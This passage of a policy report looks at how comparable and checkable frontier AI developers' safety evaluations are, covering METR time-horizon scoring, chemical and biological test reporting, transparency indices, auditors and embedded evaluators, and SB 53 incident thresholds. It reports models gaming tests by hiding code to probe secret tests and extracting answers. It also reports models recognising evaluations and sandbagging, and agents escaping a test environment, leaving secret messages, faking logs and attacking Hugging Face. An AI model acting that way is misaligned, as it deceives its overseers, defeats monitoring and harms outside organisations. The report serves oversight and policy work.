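- the scoring, such as whether a partly correct answer counts;
- the people they compare the model with, who might be students or leading experts;
- the version of the model, which may not be the one they later release.

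Developers' choices about how to run an evaluation, such as how many attempts to allow, can change a score substantially. If a model solves a task in 20% of independent attempts, the chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so it has about a 67% chance of solving the task at least once in five tries. One company could therefore accurately report 20% and another 67% for identical models.

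Differences in effort are harder to correct for. A test measures only what a model did under that test's conditions, and a more determined tester might have got a higher score, so the score is a lower bound on the model's ability. If one company shows that its model can answer at least 40% of the questions, and another shows that its model can answer at least 50%, the results don't establish which model is more capable.

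### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published three very different results from one test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

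GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the secret tests used to judge its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

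| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given; far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

An invented example shows how the treatment of cheating changes a score. A model tries 20 tasks, solves 8 honestly, cheats on 6 and fails 6. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 8 of 20, or 40%. If the tester drops the cheating attempts, the rate is 8 of 14, or 57%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 14 of 20, or 70%. The effect was much larger in METR's test, partly because dropping the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a long time horizon.

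A company that wants to know whether a model can do an engineer's job should count cheating as failure. But a model that breaks into the hidden tests has shown a real skill, though not the one the task was meant to measure, and an official worried about models escaping human control might not want to score that as zero.

The choice of how to score cheating also affects comparisons between models. According to Transformer, a time horizon of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, its time horizon would be more than 20 times that of Opus 4.6, unless METR also rescored Opus 4.6's cheating. Results can't be converted from one method to the other by a fixed factor, because some models cheat more than others. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can also change how often a model cheats, so two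 companies using the same tasks and scoring rule might still get different amounts of cheating.

METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks. A legislator who saw only one of the figures could not have reached that judgment. A company could probably meet SB 53's duty to summarise its risk assessments by reporting one figure without an interval.

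### Three reports on biological and chemical risk

Biological and chemical weapons should be one of the easier areas to compare, since there seems to be more agreement on the dangerous thresholds than in most other areas. But in the spring of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic reached different conclusions about models they released five weeks apart. OpenAI treated o3 as below its High threshold, while Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter protections.

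*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the two companies' reports with Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory protocols, but they differed in how they ran it and in what else they tested.

| | OpenAI, o3 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
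|---|---|---|---|
| Date of report | 16 April 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 27 June 2025 |
| Virology test | Choose the one correct answer | Choose every correct answer | Choose the one correct answer |
| Experts' scores on that test | Included | Included | Omitted |
| Labelled confidence intervals on that test | No | No | Yes |
| Other tests | Open-ended questions on lab protocols; long-form biorisk questions; practical know-how and troubleshooting | Four sets of lab questions; long-form virology tasks; bioweapons knowledge; creative biology; computational biology | Three sets of lab questions; a proxy test for knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction |

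The companies' decisions do not show that Opus 4 was more dangerous than o3. Anthropic acted on a doubt it could not resolve, so its decision may reflect greater caution rather than a more capable model. The companies' thresholds also differed, since Anthropic's included radiological and nuclear weapons and OpenAI's did not. The virology scores do not show which model was more dangerous either, because o3 had to choose only one correct answer, which is much easier than choosing every correct answer, as Opus 4 had to do.

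The choice of test format hid a difference between two of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on an easier version of the virology test. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been saturated, meaning that strong models could no longer be told apart by their scores. SecureBio published its recommended version only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored an official method. Still, a bill that banned the release of any model scoring above 50% would have blocked o3 if regulators used the easier version, but not if they used the harder one.

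Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other studies and found that the model beat human experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The comparison is not quite fair on the virology test, because the experts took a harder version than Gemini did.

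Risk levels such as High are more useful for comparing models from the same company than models from different companies. OpenAI's High rating for GPT-5.6 in 2026 suggests that it considered the model more dangerous than o3, but does not show whether the model is more dangerous than one from Anthropic. In 2025 comments on the draft California report, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit, argued that classifying a model's risk only as "low" or "medium" has limited value, because it gives researchers too little detail and officials too little nuance. CDT wanted companies to publish enough for independent experts to analyse, criticise and repeat the tests.

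### A standard for reporting tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria, in six categories, for reporting on written tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under these criteria, a company should report which threat a test is relevant to, how the testers built and scored it, which version of the model they used and which safeguards were active. It should also report how they drew out the model's abilities, how many times they ran the test, how uncertain the result is and how well people did on the test. Finally, it should state what it concluded and what evidence would have changed that conclusion.

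These criteria cover most of the choices that make scores hard to compare. Some details could help an attacker, so the standard lets a company withhold them from the public if it shows them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes that party's statement.

STREAM does not specify which tests a company should run or measure whether a test is any good. Two companies could follow it fully and still publish scores from different tests, but a reader would know why the scores differ and could sometimes allow for it. If OpenAI had explained in its report how the easier virology format might affect the scores, a reader might have been less quick to assume that o3 was no better than o1.

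Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade the three reports from spring 2025. For most tests, two analysts graded independently, then all three analysts met to settle disagreements and asked the companies for comments. Some criteria are alternatives, such as the separate ones for human and automated grading, leaving 23 to score. Eight of these were fully met by at least one report and another 8 only partly, but no report met the remaining 7. OpenAI met or partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its protocol test, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form biorisk questions. Google's highest score on any test was 5 of 19, and Anthropic's was 11 of 23.

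If each company copied the others' best practices, all three reports would improve considerably, but some of the most important gaps would remain. None of the companies fully described how it had drawn out the model's abilities, so a reader comparing two low scores cannot tell whether the models lacked the ability or the testers did too little to draw it out. None gave an example test question or stated concretely what results would have overturned its conclusion.

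These grades have several limitations. All three graders had helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some items differently. The companies wrote their reports before STREAM and SB 53, several generations of models ago, and the graders' impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time. STREAM's first version also leaves out adversarial testing and studies of how much a model helps real people with a task, which may be better evidence of danger than exam questions.

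### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest survey of what companies disclose is an annual index that researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled public information for the other six. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta were in the middle.

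The results on testing show how little an outsider could do with most of the published scores:

| What the company disclosed about its main model | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Who it contracted to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts to rerun its capability tests | 2 |
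| Code and prompts to rerun its risk tests | 1 |
| How far its training data overlapped with its test questions | 0 |

Companies have commercial reasons to report capability scores more readily than risk results. Good capability scores help sell a model, while a published risk could be used against the company in court. Training data also affects whether scores can be compared, because a model that saw the test questions during training may answer them from memory. If one company's training data contained the test and another's did not, their scores would not be comparable even if the testing were otherwise identical.

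The four companies that reported risk tests at release were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, and only IBM published enough for others to repeat them. The index also covers topics such as energy use and training data, so a high total does not mean that a company's safety tests are good. It describes models from around May 2025, before SB 53, so it could serve as a baseline for judging whether the law has improved reporting.

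### Do uniform fields solve the problem?

The European Union has already tried uniform reporting on a large scale. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms such as TikTok and YouTube to send an explanation of every content moderation decision to a public database. Each explanation uses the same 35 fields, and in one of them the platform must pick one of 17 categories, such as animal welfare or protection of minors. The European Commission, which runs the database, counted about 3.8 billion explanations over a recent six-month period, and the most common category was "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

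That category gives almost no information about what a user did wrong. *Automated Transparency* (2024), as cited by Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, examined a sample of 131 million explanations and found that more than 99.8% of decisions were based on the platform's own terms rather than on a law. Ranucci and colleagues blame this partly on the format. Anything a platform bans is a breach of its terms, so a platform that removes an illegal product can truthfully choose either the specific category or the vague one, and it has no guidance on which to prefer. The vague category also lists age restrictions among its examples, which overlap with protection of minors.

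The same list of categories also has to cover very different services. Ranucci and colleagues used a language model to match the terms of 31 services to the categories, and found that Wikipedia's rules fitted only two of the 14 specific ones. The model often disagreed with the human who checked a sample of its matches, so the researchers rely more on the overlaps visible in the format itself. They recommend more mandatory fields and different formats for different types of service.

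Platforms tend to skip optional fields. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) describes earlier research in which platforms formally complied but left out many informative details, and *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) concludes that the reporting tools make this possible. The format also has no place for some information a reader would want. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) applies ten questions about what the record of a decision should preserve, and only four can be fully answered using the format.

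Numbers in the same field can also mean different things. Ranucci and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok reported nearly 350 times more moderation actions per user than X. A reader cannot easily tell from the database alone whether TikTok's users break more rules, TikTok enforces its rules more strictly, or the two companies count differently.

Researchers have checked the data twice. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. They compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, with X the worst. The Commission then introduced common templates for the transparency reports from July 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*,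 repeated the analysis with 630 million records from the following six months. All eight platforms still had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness.

One of the stranger figures came from YouTube, which reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands. The country has 18 million residents, and adding 8.5 million businesses and 2 million monthly tourists still gives only 28.5 million possible users. Google complained that the Commission had not given precise guidance on how to count users. It was partly right, since companies filling in the same field will not report comparable numbers unless the rules say how to measure them.

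But the common formats did help. They let researchers check hundreds of millions of records with software, and some fields were informative. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, which drew on social media reporting to design a similar report for AI, cites X's first disclosure under the law, which listed more than 2,000 content moderators whose main language was English and at most two for each of several other languages, including Dutch and Polish. Most people would interpret a count of moderators by language in much the same way, but they are more likely to differ over a category such as "other violation".

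AI reporting rules could run into the same problem as the EU's Digital Services Act, under which platforms report a category for each moderation decision but interpret the categories differently. Every developer would fill in a field for a model's "biological risk tier", but each would decide what the tier meant. Fields for the number of attempts, the tools allowed and whether the safeguards were on would be easier to compare, as counts of moderators are. AI regulators do have one advantage over the European Commission. A few frontier developers publish a few reports a year, so officials could read each one and ask about anything odd, which nobody can do with the billions of records in the Commission's moderation database.

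### The case against standardising too early

Requiring every developer to run the same tests would be a more direct solution, but officials might choose the wrong ones. If a state had required the easier virology test in early 2025, the official record would have shown no progress between o1 and o3. Companies would also have had less reason to develop a harder test, since they would still have had to run and report the old one. Similarly, METR's time-horizon tasks gave useful measurements of earlier models but not a reliable one of GPT-5.6 Sol, so a law that named those tasks would now require companies to publish a number METR does not trust.

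Companies also have an obvious incentive to game a mandatory test. McCaslin and colleagues cite research showing that companies have tested several variants of a model in ways that overfit particular benchmarks, which raises scores without a matching gain in ability. If the test measured a dangerous capability, a company would instead be tempted to score low, and might put little effort into a test it would prefer its model to fail.

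Fixed formats are hard to repair later because companies build their reporting systems around them. The European Commission revised its templates almost two years after the database opened, but many of the old problems remained. Schuett and colleagues' argument for starting with principles also applies here. CDT described the science of AI assessment as so new that even well-meant tests are often seriously flawed.

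Changing the tests too often also makes scores hard to compare over time, as the transparency index shows. Its average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the criteria had changed. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. Some became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model can do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for. Companies' behaviour also got worse in some respects. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped publishing the computing power it used in training, although its overall score was among the highest. It is hard to tell how much of the fall came from the companies and how much from the new criteria.

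These objections apply much more to requiring companies to run the same tests than to requiring them to describe their tests in the same way. A rule that companies must state the number of attempts, the tools, the safeguards and the model version would still make sense if every current test became obsolete next year. The rule would not make scores comparable, but it would help readers see when they are not. McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM "version 1" and expect to revise it as the science improves. New York's new AI office might be able to adopt something like it.

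Officials could also ask every developer to run one or two common tests alongside its own, and to replace those tests when they no longer distinguish between models. To keep results comparable over time, developers would run the old and new versions on the same models for one round. The virology results for o1 and o3 show why this would be useful. Both models have scores on both versions, so a reader can see that the apparent lack of progress came from the test.

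## Whether outsiders can verify what developers report

Even if every developer described its tests in the same way, readers would still have to trust the company's account of what happened in them. California's "trust but verify" approach depends on someone checking those accounts, but SB 53 requires no audits and gives no state office the right to test a model, so for now most of the checking is left to outsiders who get access from the companies.

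### What a checker can confirm

Suppose a developer reports that its testers asked a new model 300 times for help making a biological weapon, and that the model never gave useful help. An outsider could check whether the company ran the test, whether the test gave the stated result, whether repeating the test gives the same result, and whether the test measures the danger. These checks need different kinds of access.

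To confirm that a company ran a test, an outside checker needs dated logs and perhaps an interview with the testers. The logs are only as reliable as the system that keeps them. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat the software that records their AI's actions as critical to security.

To confirm a result that a developer reports from 300 test attempts, an outside checker needs the transcripts of all 300 and the rules for scoring them. She might find that the testers scored a partly useful answer as harmless, or left out attempts that crashed. A system card rarely contains enough information for this check.

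To repeat a developer's test, an outsider needs the same version of the model, the same questions and tools, and enough computing time. Outsiders can buy access to a released model, but only with its safeguards on. If the developer tested the model without safeguards, only the developer can supply that version.

Judging whether a test measures the danger takes expertise as well as access. A virologist might object that the questions covered only the easy steps, or that a real attacker would work with the model for weeks instead of sending single requests. Outsiders cannot settle such objections by reading logs, and experts may disagree about them.

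The phrase "independently assessed" can therefore mean very different things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from time-limited examinations of a system to continuous checks using methods that should still work if someone tries to deceive the auditors. The paper also finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information.

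### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose the checker confirms the logs and the scoring, and the model really gave no useful help in 300 attempts. If the attempts are independent and the model's true rate of giving such help is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. That chance is about 5% when p is 1%, and it falls as p rises, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%.

If 300 test runs produce no useful help with a biological weapon, the true rate may be zero, but its upper bound is still about 1%, or 10,000 cases over a million uses. The upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs, so a tester would need about three million of them to bring it down to one in a million. That is impractical if each attempt takes hours or needs an expert to grade it.

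The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but attackers look for the few requests that work instead of choosing requests at random. A skilled person who searches deliberately for weaknesses can therefore find problems that thousands of repeated runs would miss. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and had found several vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system and had also found vulnerabilities. METR calls the vulnerabilities in both systems novel, so the two companies had apparently not found them themselves.

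### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens the calculation further. Suppose the model recognises the test in 90% of runs and always behaves well when it does. Only about 30 of the 300 runs then show how it would behave in ordinary use, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 10%.

| Runs with no bad outcome | Possible cases in a million uses | Possible cases if the model recognised 90% of the tests |
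|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 | 10 |

If the model recognises every test, even many clean runs put no upper limit on how often it misbehaves in use. Repeating the test does not help, because the model will probably recognise it again. A checker could confirm that the company ran the test, reported it accurately and would get the same result again, and still learn little about how the model behaves with customers. A model that recognised a test of ability could also perform worse than it is able to.

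If the company lets testers read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, they can look there for signs that the model recognised the test. But a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, and the company's training may have hidden the signs. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore asks whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. It also recommends studying a developer's internal incidents. These happen during real work, so they can show how a model behaves when it has less reason to suspect a test.

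Outside evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough: evaluation awareness, the possibility that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, and the fact that many risks depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it has been preparing to work as an embedded evaluator, but a test of the finished model seems unlikely to reveal what an earlier version did inside the company.

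### What outside reviewers found in 2026

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people at the company used Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR additional unpublished material, and METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

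METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's summary of the results also counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

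METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone, but newer evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields. A legislator who read only Anthropic's report would therefore have reached the right conclusion from poor evidence. The same kind of survey could give the same reassurance about a later model that was dangerous.

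The miscounted answer was a small mistake, but readers of a published summary could hardly have spotted it. The survey's weakness mattered more, and METR needed judgement as well as access to identify it. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report, and it published reviews of both the original and the revised version, so outsiders can see what changed.

Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would improve the report in places.

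Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to stop.

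Outside reviews take time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's report of August 2026 covered events only up to 15 July. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could request an outside review of the report but had not done so when he wrote. METR reviewed two sections anyway and published the second review on 5 November, almost four months after the period the report covered ended. By then METR had tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

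### Who pays, who chooses and what the public sees

Illinois, California and the United Kingdom have each set up a different arrangement for outside checks, and the companies have added their own.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the checker | What the public sees | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Presumably the developer | The developer | A redacted summary of the audit | Compliance with the developer's framework |
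| California's SB 813 | Usually the developer, if it wants a check | The developer; the state approves organisations | The state's criteria; no duty to publish findings on a developer | Risks, so possibly the framework's adequacy |
| California's AB 1405, from 2029 | Whoever orders the audit | Whoever orders it, from a state register | The register; the company audited gets the report | Compliance with state law |
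| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR takes no payment | The developer | METR's own reports on Anthropic; some others need permission | Models and practices, so possibly the framework's adequacy |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | The institute, but companies decide on early access | Test results and trends | What models can do |

Of these arrangements, only Illinois's requires developers to undergo an audit. According to National Law Review, the state's emergency management agency and attorney general get the full reports, so officials who could sue a company will see more than its public statements. But the developer hires the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

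The Illinois audits cover only compliance with the developer's own framework, so they will probably be most useful for checking whether a company ran its tests and reported them accurately.

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills on outside checks, including Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813. The bill's text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how organisations can qualify as independent verification organisations, which would assess the risks of AI systems. It does not require any developer to undergo an evaluation, although McNerney's office presents the bill as establishing independent, third-party evaluations of AI.

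Developers have one legal reason to hire such an organisation. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard will count as relevant evidence, though it will not decide the case. The company being assessed may pay the organisation reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The organisation could still favour the company in the hope of being hired again.

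Each approved organisation must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and any funding changes that might affect its independence. If the agency uses all the time it has, the first reports will arrive in 2029. The reports don't have to include what an organisation found at any company, but legislators could still learn from them which tests the evaluators trust. The agency must also report on working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

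AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or carries out certain AI audits will have to register with the state from 2029, and the public will be able to report auditors for misconduct. An auditor may not do an audit if it has a financial interest or other relationship likely to impair its independence. An earlier version would have banned auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final act bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. The auditor must give its report to the company audited, so the report may not help officials much.

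Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's, get much closer to the work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give METR this kind of access. The evaluators are supposed to see the evidence that Anthropic keeps private and publish their conclusions.

*Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (UA.News, relaying a TechCrunch report) describes some of the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot block METR's publications, but it can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may then say publicly whether it thought a removal was justified. This is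 much more access than evaluators have usually had. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about the Hugging Face attack, the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI.

METR is the only evaluator with the highest level of access to Anthropic. Evaluators on the middle level get less information but can publish without approval. Those on the lowest level, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A legislator who reads that several independent evaluators found no serious problem should therefore ask which of them could have reported one without Anthropic's permission.

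METR does not accept payment for its assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. Most of its money comes from other sources, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

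Refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent, because the company can still withdraw the evaluator's access. METR was unusually frank about the limits of its independence after its study of the four companies. It said that it had let each company leave the study without public notice, had set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly support and that mattered little to its conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions but says it did not design the study to provide robust accountability. Readers can probably rely more on the accuracy of such METR reports than on their completeness.

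OpenAI has moved more slowly. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and calls the partners credible, but argues that the agreements provide less access than Altman promised. He points out that OpenAI linked them to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge, and he hopes that this first phase will lead to something stronger.

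Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputes this account and says that working with independent safety organisations remains a core part of its safety work. Whichever account is right, employees who fear dismissal may not tell evaluators about a test that went badly. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on safety.

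Companies have a legitimate reason to limit access, since every outsider who holds their secrets is another possible target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

A government tester does not need a company's money and has less reason to fear losing its goodwill. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, presents results from the institute's own tests by model release date. The cyber tasks range from non-expert to expert level, and other tests include simplified versions of AI research and of a model copying itself to other computers. Because one organisation ran the tests, the results may track changes in capability more reliably than scores that each company produced in its own way. The results do not show whether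 a particular company's safety framework is adequate.

The institute relies on developers to voluntarily give it access to models before release. The European Commission has the legal power to evaluate a model itself, so it could test one whose developer had refused to give outsiders access.

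## Which incidents get reported

Outside evaluators have access to only a few companies, and only for as long as those companies allow it. Incident reports should reach officials from every frontier developer, whether or not it has an outside evaluator. But a developer has to report only events that meet the law's reporting threshold.

Suppose the law requires reports only of injuries, and one loss of control in 500 injures somebody (an invented figure). If a company loses control of its AI systems 80 times in a year, there is about an 85% chance that nobody gets hurt and the state receives no report. If the company loses control 240 times the next year, that chance is still about 62%. Officials would more likely than not receive no reports in either year, although losses of control had tripled.

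A lower threshold would reveal the change much sooner but also bring in many trivial reports. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues study how governments collect reports of harmful events. They warn that broad or vague reporting duties can discourage people from taking part or fill the system with poor data. They recommend mandatory reports for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reports for everything else. California has enacted something close to the mandatory part of this recommendation.

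### The definition in SB 53

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) require actual harm. Unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control count only if they cause "death or bodily injury", and the third kind is harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A risk can be catastrophic because of $1 billion in property damage, which includes damage to intangible property, so destroyed data could count. A fall in a company's share price would not, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

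In the remaining kind of incident, a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Nobody has to be hurt, but the deception must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the act does not explain.

Legislators added the injury conditions late. An analysis for the California Legislature lists an amendment that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", and the commentary *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* identifies those categories as the ones covering model weights and loss of control. Under the earlier text, a developer would have had to report losing control of a frontier model even if the model did no damage.

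The legislature wrote in the act's findings that timely reports keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The narrower definition fits poorly with that finding, because an emerging risk has often not hurt anyone yet.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that should have had no internet access. AI agents running on the models got online anyway. Over about two and a half days, hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

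METR's investigators found that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Mission Local describes the aim as essentially stealing the answers to the test, but METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

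On 10 August a State Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the committee that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

His conclusion is easy to follow for three of the four kinds of incident. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but nobody appears to have been injured. The incident was also a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, one of the types of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion.

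The category for deceptive models is harder to rule out. Faking activity logs looks like a deceptive technique against the developer's monitoring. The agents were in an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests "designed to elicit this behavior" arguably does not apply. Mission Local paraphrases the law as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation", and an official who read it that way would exclude any incident during a test.

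The case would then depend on whether the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. But the agents attacked a single company while trying to do well on a test, and nothing suggests they came close to causing mass harm. Reasonable officials could probably decide either way.

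Snow also gave his answer before much of the evidence was public. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published their reports on 26 August, 16 days after the hearing. The Office of Emergency Services has since defended a narrow reading of SB 53, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". If the event had been reportable, OpenAI's report would have been due by about 4 August, 15 days after the company traced the attack to its own agents.

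The state depends on the company to make this judgment first. If a developer decides an event is below the threshold, it files nothing, and the office has no reason to look at the event unless someone else draws attention to it. Hugging Face could raise the alarm because it noticed the intrusion. When agents deceive only their own developer, there may be no outside victim to raise it.

European rules might have required a report within five days, since OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice. However, the AI Act's duties apply to models on the European market, and it is unclear how far they cover a test that included an unreleased model. Any report to the AI Office would also have been confidential.

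Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believed the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed that bill but has since called for strengthening SB 53.

### The other breaches of 2026

The Hugging Face attack led companies and journalists to reveal other cases. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Meta has also publicised an incident in which its AI got into another organisation's systems.

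In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with four more incidents, all involving models from OpenAI or Anthropic. In one, an agent got into an Australian government healthcare database, and in another, an agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These are allegations, although the plaintiffs cite press coverage for each.

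| Incident | Date of event | When the developer knew | How the public learned | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
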